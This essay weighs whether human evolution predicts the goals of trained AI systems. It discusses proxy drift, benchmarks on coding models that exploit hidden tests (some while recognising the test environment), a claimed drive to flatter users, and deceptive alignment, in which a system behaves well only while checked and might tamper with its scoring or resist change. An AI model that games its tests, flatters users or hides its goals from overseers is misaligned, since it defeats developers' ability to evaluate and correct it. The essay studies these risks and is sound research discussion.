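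In Singh and colleagues' simulated worlds, the fitness criterion was fixed, but the best reward still differed from it by penalising thirst, which wasn't part of the fitness measure. A drive can also stay the same while its results change. Byrnes illustrates this with Ev, an imaginary demigod who designed human beings 100,000 years ago so that each would leave as many descendants as possible. She gave them hunger, pain and curiosity, tested them in Africa, and left. When she returns today, people still have those drives, but they also have ice cream, open-world video games, hormonal birth control, and drugs they take because they dislike feeling hungry. Ev would be astonished, even though her aim never changed. Whether she would be disappointed depends on the details of that aim, which Byrnes can choose freely because he invented her.

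Developers don't keep to one criterion either. They train a language model first to predict text, then to imitate examples, then to earn good ratings from people and to pass automatic tests. In Brown and Young's agents with two training stages, preferences from the first stage persisted after the second, even for features that the second goal didn't have. When the two goals shared a feature, agents valued that feature more and learned to value the second goal's new feature less. In such cases, reversing the order of the stages could change an agent's final preferences considerably. If language models behave similarly, values from early training, good or bad, may persist through later training.

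### A goal that the learner can represent

No early human had the idea of inclusive fitness. Pope's earlier essay, *Evolution is a bad analogy for AGI*, concludes that selection could not have made people value it, because selection needs variation and our ancestors didn't vary in how much they cared about an idea none of them had. Hubinger and colleagues made a similar point in 2019. An early human's senses gave no information about DNA, so the genome would have had to build in the whole concept, as well as how actions affect fitness. Food and pain were much easier to specify, because people could sense them directly.

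Language models are in a very different position because they learn from an enormous amount of writing about kindness, honesty and harm before developers start to shape their behaviour. Later training can then attach a goal to concepts the model already has.

One reply is that people have long known about grandchildren, and a wish for as many as possible would have tracked fitness much more closely than a sweet tooth does. Yet hardly anyone lives by such a wish, so the lack of a concept of fitness can't be the whole explanation.

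A trained model can understand what would help people, whereas our ancestors could not understand fitness. This is probably the most important difference between the two cases, because it removes the main reason selection settled on crude proxies like sweetness. But it doesn't make training choose the goal of helping people over the goal of getting their approval. A model that understands what would help people also understands what they would approve of, and Yudkowsky and Soares stress that training data often fit both goals equally well.

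### Inspection and retraining

Ev left her creations alone for 100,000 years, whereas developers can test an AI system before release, monitor it in use, examine its internal workings and retrain it. Byrnes accepts that this difference matters a good deal.

Pope expects good behaviour to carry over as AI systems improve. He lists eight techniques for shaping a model's behaviour and eleven recent technical advances, and expects no catastrophic conflict between any technique and any advance. He thinks there would be smaller problems that ordinary engineering could fix, and recommends measuring them. He is more worried about systems that repeatedly refine their own training data, since this could produce strange feedback loops.

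Byrnes attributes another optimistic argument to Pope and Beren Millidge, that working out what people want is generally easier than working out how to achieve it. Someone with no idea how to make a super-plague can still firmly oppose making one. A system that had learned human preferences could then identify what to avoid, even in work that no person could follow.

Byrnes's doubts concern systems that produce new ideas, judge which are sound, and keep building on the good ones. Humans did this and created options that none of their ancestors had faced. An AI doing the same would repeatedly change the conditions it operates in. Tests before release can't include options that nobody has thought of yet, and supervisors may be unable to keep up. In early 2025 Byrnes judged that publicly available models couldn't do this to any significant degree. AI systems have since proved long-standing mathematical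 conjectures, although in mathematics a proof checker can check which ideas are sound. Byrnes is unsure how an AI's goals would hold up under such changes, but leans pessimistic.

For now, developers have the advantage of being able to correct failures quickly. In Metoyer's experiments, a small penalty for using the reset button restored good behaviour, and developers can apply such fixes within weeks. But they have to notice the failure first, and someone has to be able to retrain the system.

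### Whether the human case adds evidence

Ben Garfinkel, who posts on the Effective Altruism Forum as bgarfinkel, describes the evolution of human intelligence and values as "a single datapoint" that differs from AI in many important ways. *Evolution is a bad analogy for AGI* takes a similar view and gives rough weights to the evidence on how inner goals relate to an outer criterion. Pope gave about 4% to human evolution, about 60% to learning during human lives, and the rest to other evidence. He later said he had moved a lot of weight to results from machine learning. These weights are only impressions, but the change seems sensible because people can run experiments on AI systems and can't rerun human evolution.

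A sceptic can also ask whether the opposite finding would have been any better. If selection had produced people who cared only about preserving their genes, then by analogy training would produce AI systems that cared only about preserving their parameters, and those systems would have a reason to resist being changed. If that would have been alarming, it seems odd to be alarmed as well that human drives did not preserve selection's criterion.

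The puzzle goes away once we distinguish the selection criterion from what a designer wants. No developer wants an AI devoted to its own parameters or its training score. Developers need to predict a mind's goals from how they trained it, and human evolution gives mixed evidence on whether they can. Killing was often dangerous for our ancestors because the victim's friends might take revenge. Most people now have a strong aversion to killing, even with weapons no ancestor ever saw, though the aversion is probably weaker for a drone strike than for a rock. Someone who hopes to train an AI to avoid violence could find this moderately encouraging.

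Humans are a counterexample to the claim that a mind must adopt the criterion that shaped it. Someone who already accepts that past results don't determine a mind's goals will learn little more from the human case and would do better to study AI systems.

### Models that exploit their tests

Much of the training of coding models relies on automatic tests. *Coding or Cheating?* (2026) describes the usual setup, in which a model gets a codebase and a description of a problem, and earns a reward if its solution passes hidden tests. Passing the tests is a proxy for solving the problem. A model is *reward hacking* if it passes in a way its developers didn't intend, such as by finding the answer somewhere instead of working it out.

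*Coding or Cheating?* selected hard tasks from a large pool by measuring how much a model's results varied between attempts. On these tasks, the leading models tended to obtain the answer without deriving it, though they differed in how often they did this and how far they went. Some identified their environment as a test and still exploited it.

*BAITBENCH* (2026) measures how often agents take optional shortcuts planted in machine-learning tasks. Claude Opus 4.6 had the highest rate, at 76.1%, and Kimi K2.5 had the lowest, at 20.8%. Of the seven agents tested, five took a shortcut more than half the time. A change to the prompt lowered the rate by only about six percentage points. The measured rate also depends on what counts as hacking. On a task with no real pattern to find, the rate was 16.3%, although agents often read the answers to the test data and used them to compare candidate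 solutions. Under the judges' instructions, reading the answers didn't count by itself if the submitted solution didn't build them in and did no better than chance on fresh data.

*Reward Hacking Benchmark* (2026) reports much lower rates of reward hacking in tool-use tasks, from 0% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.5 to 13.9% for DeepSeek-R1-Zero. Sonnet 4.5 completed 86.2% of the tasks and Opus 4.5 completed 88.5%, so their 0% rates weren't due to failing the tasks. *EvilGenie* (2025) found some hacking in all three commercial coding agents it tested, but much more on 9 ambiguous problems than on 145 clear ones. The hacking rate also fell over time among Anthropic's reasoning models.

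These results include good evidence that a model can keep behaving as intended when a shortcut is available. But Opus 4.5 took no shortcuts on one benchmark, while its successor, Opus 4.6, took them in about three-quarters of cases on another. Different tasks and definitions probably explain most of that gap. If so, finding no shortcuts on one benchmark is weak evidence of what will happen on another.

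Reward hacking also differs from the human case because a model that cheats on a test scores well on the criterion that trained it, whereas contraception lowers a person's fitness. The cheating mainly shows that the criterion did not capture what the developers wanted, which is known as the outer alignment problem.

Yudkowsky and Soares write that training often rewarded language models for flattering users, and that the models acquired something like a basic drive to flatter. They say this drive goes wrong when a user is at risk of psychosis, but they give no figures. A model that only predicted what raters would approve of might behave the same way. Flattery that continued where it clearly lowered the model's score would be better evidence of a drive.

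None of these benchmarks measures whether a model that learns to exploit tests also behaves worse in other ways. It may, since several 2025 and 2026 studies cited by Brown and Young found unexpected and often worrying behaviour in leading models, particularly after further training on new objectives.

The best-supported condition for proxy drift in AI is that several inner goals fit the same training. The maze agents demonstrate this, and the code-label example shows why correct feedback doesn't prevent it. It is plausible that a proxy is easier to find than the intended goal for an agent that sees only coloured shapes, but much less plausible for a model that has read about human wishes. New options are certain to appear as people give AI systems more to do. Slow correction is mostly absent today, but it could arise if systems acted faster than people could check. These experiments don't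 show whether a very capable system's goals would be as strange as Yudkowsky and Soares expect.

### When a system pursues the score itself

The argument from evolution implies that a trained system will pursue something other than the criterion it was trained on, but the system might instead adopt that criterion too faithfully. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith compares people who value fitness itself, those who value something closely correlated with it, and those who pursue fitness as a means to something else.

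Three hypothetical women in an ancestral village each raise six children. Ama wants descendants, Bela loves looking after children, and Cora wants to run the village and needs a large family behind her. Selection favours all three equally, and we can't tell their motives apart by counting their children. Their choices differ only when circumstances change. If orphans arrive from another valley, Bela gladly takes them in, but Ama sees no reason to. If Cora finds she can rule through hired guards, she stops having children.

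A trained system might resemble any of them. One like Ama values its score, so it behaves well as long as good behaviour raises the score, and tampers with the scoring if it can. One like Bela values something that correlated with the score, perhaps helping users or getting tests to pass. One like Cora seeks a high score because it expects this to help it pursue another goal after training. Hubinger and colleagues call this *deceptive alignment*. It is the hardest of the three to detect because the system has a reason to look good whenever somebody is checking.

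Unlike early humans, who had no concept of fitness, language models can learn what training is and how developers score them. So the same knowledge that lets a model pursue the intended goal also lets it pursue the score.

The way people learn during their lives gives some reason to expect trained systems to be more like Bela. The brain's closest equivalent to a training score is the activity of its reward circuits, and Pope imagines a button that would maximise this activity but kill a beloved relative. Most people would refuse to press it. They value the people and activities they have learned to find rewarding, and don't pursue the reward signal for its own sake. Byrnes agrees about individuals, and says he doesn't want to take cocaine. But he thinks whole cultures tend to drift towards things that stimulate the drives more strongly and directly, such as social media and fentanyl.

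The coding results don't show which kind of system developers are getting. A model that wanted a high score would exploit a weak test, but so would one with a narrower habit of doing whatever makes tests pass. Researchers could try to tell the two apart with tasks in which passing the visible tests would clearly lower the final score. The models that recognised a test environment and cheated anyway are slightly harder to explain as Coras, since a system trying to avoid correction would presumably behave well there, unless it expected nobody to read the record.
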